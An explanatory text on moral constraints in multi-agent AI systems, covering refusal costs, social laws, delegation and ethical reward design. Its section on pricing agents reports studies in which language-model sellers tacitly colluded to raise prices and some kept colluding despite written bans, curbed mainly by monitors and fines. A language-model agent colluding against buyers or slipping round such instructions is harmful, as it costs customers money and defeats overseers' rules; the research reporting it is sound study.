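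Utilitarianism always allows some policy, because at least one action must have the highest total utility. But it sets no limit on what the car may lose, so a policy can satisfy it and still be unfit for use. The Golden Rule protects each member separately, so it can rule out every policy. When Nashed and colleagues added a risk of accidents to some states, no policy satisfied the Golden Rule at tolerances below 0.5. They consider this an advantage because it makes developers stop and reconsider.

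A moral principle's effect on the task is measured by the largest loss in any state, so making the principle more tolerant can change the policy without reducing that loss. As the utilitarian car's tolerance rose, the car improved its results in some states, but the state with the largest loss stayed as it was. With enough tolerance, the largest loss does fall to zero.

The extension depends on good predictions. When Nashed and colleagues replaced the car's model of how its moves affect others with a uniform guess, both the utilitarian and the Golden Rule cars kept going in every state at every tolerance. An agent that cannot tell which actions help others is not restrained by a principle about their welfare. The other cars are also only affected by the first car's actions and do not plan in response to its principle, as partners would. Nashed and colleagues say that planning for all the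 agents jointly would be more accurate but would usually take far too much computation.

### Why a common-payoff team cannot gain from a constraint

Let Π be the set of all joint policies available to a common-payoff team, and let Π<sub>ρ</sub> be the subset that satisfies the constraint.

1. Every policy in Π<sub>ρ</sub> is also in Π.
2. The highest value in Π<sub>ρ</sub> therefore cannot exceed the highest value in Π.

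The proof holds for any constraint, however wise, but it assumes that the members share one payoff and have a correct model of the task, and that nothing outside the team's payoff counts. If a constraint brings a gain, at least one of these assumptions must be false.

When agents' interests conflict, a constraint on one agent can change how the others act, and all of them may end up better off. When the team's model is wrong, a constraint can help the team avoid a mistake. In work by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, for example, where hazard zones slowed vehicles down, a rescue vehicle that avoided hazards on principle completed more rescues than one whose route ignored the delays. A team with a correct model can also fail to work out its best plan, and having fewer options may then help it choose.

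The remaining gains from a refusal go to people outside the team. In the example of the transfusion kit, the team earned 10 if both vehicles crossed the square and 6 if either took the ring road. Suppose crossing also exposes the pedestrians to an expected harm worth 5. Refusing to cross then lowers the team's payoff by 4 but spares the pedestrians that harm, so the total value for everyone rises from 5 to 6.

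### Refusals the partner did not expect

The price of morality is calculated as if every agent planned with the moral constraint in mind. A partner that doesn't know about the constraint may already have committed to a plan that needs the forbidden action.

Suppose one vehicle carries blood from the depot and a second takes it over for the last part of the journey. Meeting on the far side of the market square is worth 10 to the team, and meeting at a junction on the ring road is worth 6. If the first vehicle announces that it will not cross the square, the second goes to the junction and the team gets 6. If the first vehicle gives no warning and refuses when it reaches the square, the second is already waiting on the far side and has to drive back, so the team gets 3. The announced refusal reduces the team's result by 4, which is the price of morality, while the unannounced refusal reduces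 it by 7 because the lack of warning adds a loss of 3.

A partner that only suspects a refusal must choose a meeting place without knowing what the vehicle will do. If it thinks a refusal has probability *p*, the meeting place beyond the square is worth an average of 10(1 − *p*) + 3*p* = 10 − 7*p*, compared with a certain 6 at the junction. It should choose the place beyond the square as long as *p* is below 4/7, or about 0.57. At *p* = 0.3, that choice is worth 7.9. If the vehicle always announced its intentions, the team would get 10 in 70 per cent of cases and 6 in the rest, an average of 8.8. The announcement therefore adds 0.9 per trip without changing what the vehicle is willing to do.

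An early warning of a refusal does not always help the team. In the transfusion kit example, once the first vehicle has taken the ring road, the team gets 6 whichever way the second one drives. A warning helps when the partner can use it to choose a better action. Svegliato and colleagues recommend that developers document a system's moral requirements and their limits, for instance that a car takes account of pedestrians but not of wildlife. They intend this for the car's owner, but a partner could use the same document to learn which plans to avoid.

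### How refusals add up

A team often cannot know beforehand which jobs its members will refuse, only how frequently they refuse. Even a low refusal rate can greatly reduce the chance of completing a task when every part is necessary. Suppose a task requires ten subtasks and an agent refuses each with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The probability that the agent does all ten is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60.

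If a second agent can take over whatever the first refuses, the team's chance of finishing depends on how much their refusals overlap. If the second agent refuses equally often but for unrelated reasons, both refuse a given subtask with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the team finishes with probability 0.9975<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.98. If the two share principles and apply them alike, the second agent refuses exactly what the first refused, and the probability stays at 0.60. If the second agent objects to half of what the first refuses, the probability is 0.975<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.78.

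The chance of completing the task also depends on whether an agent objects to individual subtasks or to the whole job. If it objects to a feature of the whole job, such as the customer's identity, it will refuse all ten subtasks or none. If the probability of such an objection is 0.05, the whole task gets done with probability 0.95, even without a second agent.

For a harmful task, the team's failure is the desired result. Suppose ten agents each refuse a harmful request with probability 0.9, and one willing agent is enough to carry it out. If their refusals are independent, all ten refuse with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, so the task goes ahead with probability 0.65. If the agents always refuse or accept together, it goes ahead with probability 0.10. Independent agents would each have to refuse about 99 per cent of the time to give the same protection. One willing agent is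 also enough in any team that passes refused work on to the next member, whether or not the work is harmful.

Shared refusals have no advantage when the harmful task needs all ten agents. All ten would agree to it one time in ten if their refusals were fully shared, but only one time in ten billion (0.1<sup>10</sup>) if they decided independently.

| Task | Independent refusals | Fully shared refusals |
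|---|---|---|
| **Useful, ten necessary subtasks, a second agent on standby** | done: 0.98 | done: 0.60 |
| **Harmful, one willing agent out of ten is enough** | done: 0.65 | done: 0.10 |
| **Harmful, all ten agents must take part** | done: almost never | done: 0.10 |

A designer who wants useful work to succeed and harmful work to fail therefore needs to know how many agents each job requires before choosing between diverse and uniform principles. These figures also assume that the agents rarely object to useful tasks and often object to harmful ones. If a whole team shares one mistaken principle, no member is left to correct it.

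### Sellers, buyers and the cartel

Price-fixing affects outsiders by an amount we can calculate. Suppose two sellers of the same product have no costs. Each chooses how much to sell, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity sold. Economists call this a Cournot market.

As a cartel, the sellers choose the total quantity *Q* that maximizes their joint earnings, *Q*(12 − *Q*). They sell 6 at a price of 6 and earn 36 between them. Without a cartel, each seller chooses the best quantity given what the other sells, which is (12 − *q*)/2 if the other sells *q*. Both do this when each sells 4, so the price is 4 and they earn 32 between them. The buyers' gain is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they do pay, which here is *Q*(12 − *P*)/2, where *P* is the price.

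| | Cartel | No cartel |
|---|---|---|
| **Total quantity** | 6 | 8 |
| **Price** | 6 | 4 |
| **Sellers' earnings** | 36 | 32 |
| **Buyers' gain** | 18 | 32 |
| **Total** | 54 | 64 |

If one seller has a moral constraint against price-fixing, the cartel cannot form. The refusal costs each seller 2 and gives the buyers 14.

The sellers also face a social dilemma with each other. If each has agreed to sell 3, one that secretly sells 4.5 raises its earnings from 18 to 20.25 and cuts the other's to 13.5. A seller may therefore break the cartel out of greed as well as principle, and the buyers benefit either way. But sellers who meet repeatedly can keep prices high by threatening to retaliate, so buyers can rely less on greed than on principle to protect them.

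### Price collusion among language-model agents

Language-model agents can reach high prices without any agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that agents acting as competing sellers quickly raised prices and profits above the competitive level, defined as the equilibrium of a single round. Garra (2026) describes the set-up and repeats part of it in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. They saw each other's past prices but could not exchange messages, and nobody told them to collude.

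The agents often wrote in their notes about the danger of a price war. To test whether this mattered, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing the worry, and ran the market again. The agent then set higher prices. In a Cournot market with several products, the agents in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) instead avoided competing by dividing the products between them.

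Later experiments show that the result varies with the model and the market. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in each market, using the cheapest model from each of four providers. On a scale from 0 for competitive profits to 100 per cent for the profits of a perfect cartel, markets made up only of Claude agents captured 79 per cent of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini markets 72 per cent and DeepSeek markets 24 per cent.

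Sellers in the GPT markets earned none of the extra profit available from collusion, but buyers did not benefit. GPT's prices drifted above the level a cartel would choose, and so many buyers stopped buying that the sellers lost too. Low joint profit is therefore not evidence that sellers kept prices down. In mixed markets, Gemini agents led prices upwards and earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that priced just below them.

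In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two agents built on a DeepSeek model and told to value long-run profit priced 22 per cent above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10 per cent when one agent valued only immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one could not see its rival's past prices. With five sellers, it was 3 per cent.

Prices also depend on how a firm runs the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that set a price every period from the full record of past prices kept prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced agents of the same type. None of these agents had a principle against collusion, so the competitive results come from the design of the market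 and the agents.

### Do instructions against collusion work?

Three of the experiments added an instruction to the agents' prompts, and their results disagree:

| Experiment | Instruction | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keppo and colleagues** | avoid collusion | price relative to the competitive level | +57% | −29% |
| **Garra** | a warning that the market is monitored | collusion index (0 = competitive, 1 = cartel) | 0.569 | 0.242 |
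| **Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues** | a written ban on collusion and market division | collusion tier (0 = none, 4 = severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 |

Keppo and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and ran each condition five times. The instruction stopped the collusion, but it also took prices almost down to cost, well below the competitive level, so the sellers gave up nearly all their profit. The agents seem to have changed more than the collusive part of their strategy. They priced much like agents told to care only about immediate profit, whose prices had also ended up 29 per cent below the competitive level.

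Garra's result comes from pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. After the warning, six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. The table's figures are for agents instructed not to undermine profitability. In another prompt, agents were told that lower prices increase sales. Their prices were already slightly below the competitive level before the warning, which did not lower them further.

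The largest of the three experiments found the weakest effect. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran 90 Cournot markets per condition, using three models in six pairings. The ban reduced the share of runs with severe collusion only from 50 to 44 per cent. Under the ban, pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents improved from 3.20 to 2.40 on the scale, but pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents got worse, from 2.93 to 3.60.

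GPT-5 Mini overcomplied with an instruction against collusion in one experiment and did worse under a ban in another. The kind of market may explain part of this. A seller that sets one price can comply by lowering it, but one that divides its output between several products has to work out what a competitor would have produced, and no single quantity is obviously forbidden. The experiments also differed in their wording and their measures of collusion, and neither separates these causes.

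These instructions are also weaker than a moral constraint. The prompts left every price and quantity available and told the agent to pursue profit as well, so the agent could treat the instructions as one consideration among several.

Penalties had a more dependable effect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a program that monitored the market for signs of collusion and could warn, fine or suspend a seller. The average tier fell to 1.82, the share of severe cases fell to 5.6 per cent, and all six pairings improved. Garra deducted expected damages from the profits of sellers that kept prices high, without telling them the formula, and the index fell to 0.080. These penalties do not depend on any agent refusing, since even a purely selfish seller has reason to respond to them.

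A firm has little reason to give its pricing agent a principle that lowers the firm's profit to benefit its customers. Keppo and colleagues raise this problem with their own instruction, and add that a regulator might be unable to verify that a firm had used it.

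## When does ruling out actions leave every agent better off?

In a social dilemma, a constraint can leave every agent better off if all of them accept it. When the two delivery robots from rival firms are free to choose, both leave the other's parcel behind and get 1 each. If both have a moral constraint against leaving parcels behind, they can only carry them, and both get 3. By contrast, a constraint against price-fixing benefits customers but costs the sellers money.

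Each robot's own constraint still lowers its payoff, since it would earn more by leaving the parcel whatever its partner did. The gain comes from the partner's constraint. Starting from mutual defection, binding the first robot alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, and binding the second as well raises the first robot's payoff to 3. A selfish robot would accept the rule only as part of a bargain that covered both of them.

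### Giving up an option to influence others

In some games an agent gains from constraining itself, because other agents respond to the constraint. The economist Thomas Schelling based his account of commitment on this idea. When an agent visibly gives up an option, others plan around the options it still has. In the standard example, an army burns the bridge behind it, and an enemy that sees the army cannot retreat may decide not to fight.

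The Stag Hunt, in which each hunter wants to go after the stag only if the other will, works the same way. Suppose the first hunter leaves the hare traps at home and the second sees this. The second now gets 1 by joining the stag hunt and 0 by going after hares, so both hunt the stag. The first hunter gains by giving up the option that made the second doubt that the first would hunt the stag.

This works only if the partner believes it. If the second hunter doesn't notice the missing traps and goes after hares, the first gets −1.2. Belief matters less for the robots, because a rule that leaves each of them only one action works whatever they expect of each other.

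The rule has to cover both robots and remove every action that would spoil the outcome. Suppose a robot can obey the rule by taking the parcel and dumping it at the first corner, which leaves it with 0.5 less than if it had left the parcel at the depot. A robot that dumps its parcel then gets 4.5 if its partner delivers and 0.5 if its partner also dumps, compared with 3 and 0 for delivering. So both robots dump their parcels and get 0.5 each, less than they got without the rule.

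### Traffic laws for robots

A rule can also help agents that have no conflict of interest but get in each other's way. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) gives the example of a Stanford project that planned to put about 100 robots in one building, with members of the department each programming their own. A single programmer for all the robots would have to revise the programs whenever a robot arrived or left. If the robots instead negotiated every encounter, they might have little time for other tasks.

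A social law lies between these extremes. It sets limits in advance on what all agents may do. If every robot keeps to the right, no two will meet head-on, so they don't need to negotiate. Each programmer gives up plans that involve driving on the left but can rely on the other robots to keep right.

Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out several such laws for robots on a square grid, like the aisles of a warehouse. The robots receive destinations at random times, and two robots collide if they enter the same cell. The simplest law requires every robot to keep moving along one winding loop through all the cells. The robots never collide because they all move in step, but on a grid of 100 by 100 cells a robot may need 9,999 steps to reach the cell just behind it.

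A better law requires robots that can detect others in neighbouring cells. It lays a network of one-way lanes over the grid, and the first robot to reach a junction goes first. Between the lanes are blocks of cells. Each robot enters a block at a set point and waits for a set time. It then has a fixed number of steps in which to visit its destination and reach a point from which a prescribed path leads out. The table compares the guarantees, where *t* is the number of steps the trip would take on an empty grid:

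| Law | What robots must detect | Time for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| **One winding loop** | nothing | up to *n*² |
| **Lanes and blocks** | neighbouring cells | about *t* + 2*n* |
| **Lanes and blocks, without the waits** | neighbouring cells | about 1.5*t*, if the first move after a stop takes 1.5 times as long as other moves |
| **One circuit of the whole grid** | nothing | up to 4*n* |

The two laws with lanes assume few robots for the size of the grid. Under the first, a trip of *n* steps takes about three times as long as on an empty grid. The waits cause much of the delay, but a robot can switch off while it waits, so a long trip uses almost no extra energy. Whether to include the waits therefore depends on whether time or energy matters more, and on how much time and energy a robot needs to stop and start.

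The last law is for crowded grids. It leaves the robots less freedom, and a robot with several destinations may have to go round more than once.

### Too few rules and too many

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, define what makes a law useful. In the case of two agents, agent 1 has a set of strategies *S*<sub>1</sub> and agent 2 has a set *S*<sub>2</sub>. The law forbids some strategies in each set, which we can call *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub>. A goal is a set of strategy pairs, namely the pairs that achieve it. The law is useful if it meets three conditions:

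1. For every goal *g* of agent 1, some allowed strategy *s*<sub>1</sub> achieves it whatever agent 2 lawfully does. That is, (*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>) is in *g* for every *s*<sub>2</sub> that is in *S*<sub>2</sub> but not in *F*<sub>2</sub>.
2. The same is true of every goal of agent 2.
3. Every pair of allowed strategies satisfies every safety goal, such as avoiding collisions.

The first two conditions let an agent plan without knowing the other's plans, as long as it knows the other will obey the law.

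A law can fail by forbidding too little or too much. With no law, one robot can block another or crash into it. A law against all movement would prevent every collision, but no robot would reach its destination. Each added restriction makes the other agents more predictable to an agent planning its actions, but leaves that agent with fewer actions to choose from.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore look for minimal laws. A useful law is minimal if lifting any of its prohibitions, without adding others, would mean it was no longer useful. They argue that such laws leave agents more room to adapt when their goals or surroundings change. But the result depends on which goals the designer lists. If the goals for the hospital's vehicles are only to make deliveries and avoid collisions with each other, a minimal law would drop a rule that protects pedestrians as unnecessary. Adding pedestrians'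 safety to the safety goals would keep the rule.

Useful laws can be hard to find. Shoham and Tennenholtz show that deriving one from a description of the agents' abilities and possible goals is NP-complete in general. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz found that relaxing an existing law by removing constraints is also computationally hard. But designers need to find a law only once, as long as the system stays the same, and many real systems have a structure that makes the search easier. For example, *Determination of social laws for multiagent mobilization* (Onn and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives an algorithm that produces traffic laws for any network that stays connected when one junction is closed.

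### Which laws would selfish agents keep?

All these results assume that the agents obey the law. That is reasonable when one designer controls them, but agents from different designers may have a reason to break it. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) studies when they have such a reason. It assumes cautious agents that judge each strategy by the worst payoff it could bring. A law is useful at level *t* if it allows each of two agents a strategy that guarantees at least *t* when the other obeys. It is stable only if neither agent can guarantee itself more by breaking the law while the other obeys.

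By these definitions, the rule against leaving parcels behind is useful at level 3 but not stable, because a robot that breaks it while its partner obeys gets 5. A better-designed law would not solve this problem, since only forbidding both robots to defect guarantees each of them 3.

A law that requires both hunters to go after the stag, by contrast, is useful at level 1 and stable, because a hunter who breaks it gets 0. Keeping to the right is also stable, because a robot that switches to the left risks a collision. Selfish agents will keep laws like these once they expect others to do so. In the prisoner's dilemma, something else must make the agents keep the law, such as a moral constraint, a program they cannot change or a penalty.

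### Choosing an agent in advance

People can bind themselves by handing their decisions to a program that they cannot later change. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this helps groups pay for a shared goal. Six players each started with 40 units of money and could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached 120 units, the players kept whatever money they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90 per cent chance that they would all lose their remaining money.

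If all six pay 2 units every round, the group reaches the target and each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each has a 10 per cent chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. Each player would prefer the others to pay, but free-riding is profitable only if they cover the shortfall. When the other five have paid 100 between them, the sixth does better by adding the missing 20. The game is therefore partly a coordination game, unlike the prisoner's dilemma.

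In one version, participants chose one of five agents to play for them. Three agents paid a fixed amount of 0, 2 or 4 each round. Of the other two, one paid when the rest of the group had paid little in the previous round, and the other paid when the rest had paid enough. In a second version, participants set their agent's responses themselves. In a third, three people played with three agents taken from successful groups.

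| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| **Agents chosen from five** | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| **Agents set up by participants** | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| **Three people and three agents** | 16 | 11 (69%) |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues attribute the delegated groups' higher success to commitment. Someone who chooses an agent beforehand has to think about the whole game, and cannot later give in to temptation or retaliate after feeling betrayed. Participants' choices fit this explanation, since they more often picked the agent that always paid 4, and less often picked the one that never paid, than a model based on human play had predicted.

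The evidence for an effect on success is weak, however. The results for direct play came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign participants to play directly or delegate. There were also few groups. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 8 out of 12 and 13 out of 15 would arise by chance about 36 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Combining the two delegated versions lowers this only to about 20 per cent. Payoffs also varied more under delegation, and most participants who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time.

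Even a clear effect would not have confirmed Schelling's account, because participants did not know which agents the others had chosen and so could not respond to their commitments. An earlier version of the paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), suggests that announcing the chosen agents might help more groups succeed, as pledges do. The agents were also not bound to cooperate, since a participant could commit just as firmly to paying nothing.

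A larger experiment gave a less favourable result. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, recruited 115 groups of four online. A group that contributed less than 80 in total faced a 50 per cent risk of losing everything, so players would keep 20 each on average whether everyone contributed a fair share or nobody contributed anything. Some participants programmed an agent to play for them, and others played directly. Some groups could contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round, and others any whole number from 0 to 4. After the first game, each group learned that it would play another.

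People who delegated paid something in more of the rounds, but their groups were not more successful. With three possible payments, delegated groups put more into the account, averaging about 92 in the first game, yet reached the target no more often than groups that played directly. With five possible payments, 91 per cent of the groups that played directly succeeded in each game, compared with around half of the delegated groups. Terrucha and colleagues attribute this to a lack of precision. People playing directly could adjust their payments as the total grew, while a programmed agent could adjust only in ways its owner had foreseen.

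Delegation seemed to help groups recover from failure. Among groups that played directly, those that had failed the first game paid less in the second than those that had succeeded. Delegated groups showed no such difference, and their members paid more after a failure. But the comparison includes only seven groups that played directly and failed the first game.

Participants who delegated could see how the others had programmed their agents in the first game, but everyone could then change their program before the second. So neither experiment tested a commitment that was both visible and binding. Together, the experiments suggest that committing in advance makes people more willing to contribute, but that a fixed plan can still miss a target that players could reach by adjusting as they go.

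Delegating to an agent can still be a good choice when people make mistakes in setting it up. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos et al., 2024) uses an evolutionary model to compare errors made when choosing an agent with errors made during play, and concludes that errors in the choice are less damaging. The people in the later experiment could adjust their choices during play, which may be why direct play did better there than the model would suggest.

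### Rewards that make ethical behaviour pay

A designer who cannot remove an action can make it less attractive. Suppose each delivery robot loses *f* points whenever it leaves a parcel behind:

- If *f* is below 1, leaving the parcel is still better whatever the partner does.
- If *f* is between 1 and 2, a robot does better to leave the parcel when its partner carries, and to carry when its partner leaves it. One robot may then end up exploiting the other.
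- If *f* is above 2, carrying is always better, so both robots carry and neither pays the penalty.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward, so designers can include such penalties or bonuses in the training. Manel Rodriguez-Soto, Maite Lopez-Sanchez and Juan Antonio Rodriguez-Aguilar developed a method for choosing them so that the best behaviour for the agent is also ethical. They gave the agent two kinds of reward, one for its own task and one for ethical conduct, and looked for a weight *w* on the second that was large enough:

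total value = task value + *w* × ethical value

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a review of this research, describes the team's main test environment, the "public civility game". In the game, rubbish blocks an agent's way to its goal. The agent should learn to make a detour to put the rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at the other agents.

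As a made-up example, suppose throwing the rubbish has a task value of 10 and an ethical value of 0, while using the bin has values of 7 and 1. If the ethical weight *w* is 2, throwing is worth 10 and using the bin is worth 9, so the agent learns to throw. If *w* is above 3, the agent learns to use the bin, which is worth 11 when *w* is 4.

The same reasoning gives a guarantee for any finite set of policies. The ethical policy is the one that does best at the task among those with the highest ethical value. Any policy that gains *d* in task value over it must give up some amount *e* of ethical value, so the agent will prefer the ethical policy if *w* is greater than *d*/*e*. Because the set is finite, one of these ratios is the largest, and any *w* above it rules out every unethical alternative.

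The guarantee depends on the ethical reward describing the right conduct. If an agent earned a point for each piece of rubbish it put in the bin, it could earn more points by scattering rubbish and collecting it again. The guarantee also requires the agent to find the best policy, which learning methods that use neural networks may fail to do in large environments. When several agents learn at once, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. A suitable reward can make ethical behaviour an equilibrium, but the agents may settle on a different equilibrium if the game has one.

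A weight, however large, creates a moral preference rather than a moral constraint, because it is only guaranteed to outweigh the gain from unethical actions in the environment for which the designer calculated it. If the agent later works where throwing the rubbish saves 20 points of task value, a weight of 4 will no longer stop it.

These early results come from small simulated worlds and are hard to compare with the alternatives. Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed work published before January 2024 and found that research teams rarely used the same test settings. Most teams compared their ethical agents with agents that had no ethics, rather than with agents built on a different ethical approach. Later researchers, such as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in their 2026 pricing experiments, have instead tried penalties on language-model agents already in operation.

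### Learning to enforce rules

The agents themselves can also impose penalties, but they have to learn which behaviour to punish. In 2022, Raphael Köster and colleagues studied this with learning agents that foraged for berries in a simulated world. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the illness was delayed, so agents had difficulty linking it to the berry. They learned to avoid the berry better when it was taboo and others punished agents that ate it, because the punishment came sooner than the illness.

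Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, helped the agents learn to punish violations and obey both taboos, and it improved results in the middle stages of training. This is probably because the second taboo gave agents more violations to practice punishing, and the skill carried over to the taboo that matters.

Agents that obey an arbitrary rule also pass up good food. Once they reliably avoid the poison, they have little left to learn from the extra taboo but still miss out on the food. Because the benefit comes from learning, there is less reason to expect it among agents already programmed to recognise and punish violations.

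## Can moral motives make the outcome worse?

Punishment helped the foraging agents learn to avoid poison, and the threat of it can keep selfish agents cooperating. An agent that cares about the others, or has a rule against harming them, may be unwilling to punish them. Moral motives can also make agents careless, or keep them in a bad arrangement that selfish agents would leave. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, studied several standard games to find out when such motives help and when they do harm.

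### Egoists, altruists and moralists

Let π(*x*, *y*) be the payoff an agent receives when it does *x* and its partner does *y*. Alger and Weibull compare three kinds of agent, which value an action as follows:

- Egoist: π(*x*, *y*)
- Altruist: π(*x*, *y*) + *α*π(*y*, *x*)
- Moralist: (1 − *κ*)π(*x*, *y*) + *κ*π(*x*, *x*)

The altruist and the moralist both have moral preferences, not constraints. The altruist adds to its own payoff its partner's payoff multiplied by a weight *α* between 0 and 1. The moralist gives a weight *κ*, also between 0 and 1, to what it would receive if its partner acted the same way. With *κ* = 1 it follows the Kantian rule, and with *κ* = 0 it is an egoist. Alger and Weibull chose this form because their earlier work suggests that natural selection favours it.

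In the delivery robots' dilemma, defecting on a cooperator yields 5, mutual cooperation 3, mutual defection 1 and cooperating with a defector 0. An altruist with a cooperating partner compares 3 + 3*α* with 5, so it cooperates if *α* is at least 2/3. A moralist compares 3 with 5(1 − *κ*) + *κ*, so it cooperates if *κ* is at least 1/2. If the four payoffs are instead 10, 8, 4 and 0, the altruist needs a smaller weight than the moralist, 1/4 rather than 1/3, because defecting now lowers the partner's payoff by 8 instead of 3.

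In some games the two motives lead to the same behaviour. Suppose *n* agents can contribute to a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute. Each agent gains the square root of the total contributions and loses the square of its own. When everyone contributes *x*, a small extra contribution raises every agent's gain at a rate of 1/(2√(*nx*)) and the contributor's loss at a rate of 2*x*.

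An egoist counts only its own benefit. An altruist also counts the benefit to each of the *n* − 1 others, weighted by *α*. A moralist imagines that each of the others will copy it with probability *κ*, so it expects *κ*(*n* − 1) further contributions. If *w* stands for either weight, both kinds of agent settle where:

(1 + *w*(*n* − 1)) / (2√(*nx*)) = 2*x*

For a group of four, this gives:

| Weight | Contribution per agent | Payoff per agent |
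|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| **1/3** | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| **1** | 0.63 | 1.19 |

The last row is also the best equal contribution for the group, so here more altruism or morality always helps.

Comparisons between moral motives depend on how one measures their strength. Kordonis (2016), in *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation*, considers fishers whose catch falls when others fish more. Egoists fish at a level of 0.333, although 0.25 would be best for all. With the parameter for the strength of the motive set to one half, partly Kantian fishers choose 0.286 and altruists choose 0.300, and Kordonis concludes that Kantian cooperation is more effective. But in his formula for altruists, a parameter of one half means that they weigh others' losses a third as much as their own. If they weighed them half as much, they would also choose 0.286.

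### Leaving a bad convention

Altruism and morality have different effects in the Stag Hunt. Suppose both hunters are going after hares. If one switches to the stag alone, it loses 1.2 and its partner gains nothing, so no amount of altruism gives it a reason to switch. A moralist acts as though its partner will copy it with probability *κ*, so it values the switch at −1.2(1 − *κ*) + *κ*, which is positive if *κ* is above about 0.55. A selfish hunter needs to believe with the same probability that its partner will hunt the stag. If *κ* is above that level for both hunters, hunting hares is no longer an equilibrium.

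Alger and Weibull extend this to groups choosing between two conventions. An agent earns *a* for each other agent that uses the same convention if it is the better one, and *b* if it is the worse one. If everyone else uses the worse convention, a moralist switches to the better one when *κ* is greater than *b*/*a*. An altruist doesn't switch, because switching alone would lower its own payoff and the others'.

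Others may follow the first moralists who switch. If *a* is four times *b*, an egoist switches once 20 per cent of the others have. An agent with *κ* = 0.1 switches at about 13 per cent, and one with *κ* = 0.25 is willing to go first. So if a fifth of the group has a *κ* of at least 0.25, the whole group can end up with the better convention.

The process can also stop before everyone has switched. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, five out of 100 agents switch at once, and others follow until 21 have switched. It stops there because the rest will switch only if at least 22 others already have. In their other example, only one agent switches at first, but the thresholds are spaced so that each group that switches leads the next to follow, until all 100 have switched.

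A partial switch to a better convention can leave the group worse off than no switch at all. Suppose each match is worth 1 under the old convention and 2.7 under the new one. The group earns 9,900 if everyone keeps the old convention and 26,730 if everyone switches, but only about 7,300 if 21 switch and 79 do not. The 21 moralists who switch lose most of their matches, and the other 79 agents lose some of theirs.

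### Help that makes agents careless

Agents may take fewer precautions if they expect others to help them. Suppose two robots each make a long trip, and carrying a spare battery loses a robot 2 points. A robot without a spare always runs out of power and loses 10 points unless the other robot rescues it, in which case the rescuer loses 3 points.

Egoistic robots don't rescue each other, so each carries a battery, which lowers its payoff by 2. If each robot instead counts the other's payoff at half the weight of its own, each will rescue the other, because it values a rescue at 5 and loses 3 by performing it. Each robot expects to be rescued, so it compares the 2 it would lose by carrying a battery with half of its partner's loss from the rescue, which is 1.5. Both leave their batteries behind, and each loses 3 by rescuing the other. They would do better if they could commit to never helping,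 or if a rule made them carry batteries.

Alger and Weibull cite Lindbeck and Weibull (1988) on a similar problem in families, where people save too little for old age because they expect relatives to support them. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue more generally that altruism often makes people exploitable, which can change behaviour in ways that leave the whole family worse off. They add that altruists may have trouble enforcing agreements because they are reluctant to punish betrayal.

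### Threats in repeated games

Punishment matters most when the same agents meet repeatedly. The discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is higher for patient agents and for agents that are likely to meet again.

Two agents can sustain cooperation with a strategy called grim trigger, in which each cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Let *g* be what an agent gains in the round when it defects, and *l* what it loses in every later round. The future losses are worth *δl*/(1 − *δ*) today, so cooperation holds if:

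*δ* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *l*)

In the robots' dilemma, an egoist gains 2 by defecting and then loses 2 per round, so the discount factor must be at least 0.50. Weak moral preferences lower this requirement:

| Agents | Gain *g* | Later loss *l* | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Egoists** | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| **Altruists, *α* = 0.2** | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.37 |
| **Moralists, *κ* = 0.2** | 1.2 | 2 | 0.38 |

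An altruist gains less from defecting because defection hurts its partner, and loses more from the punishment because it hurts both of them.

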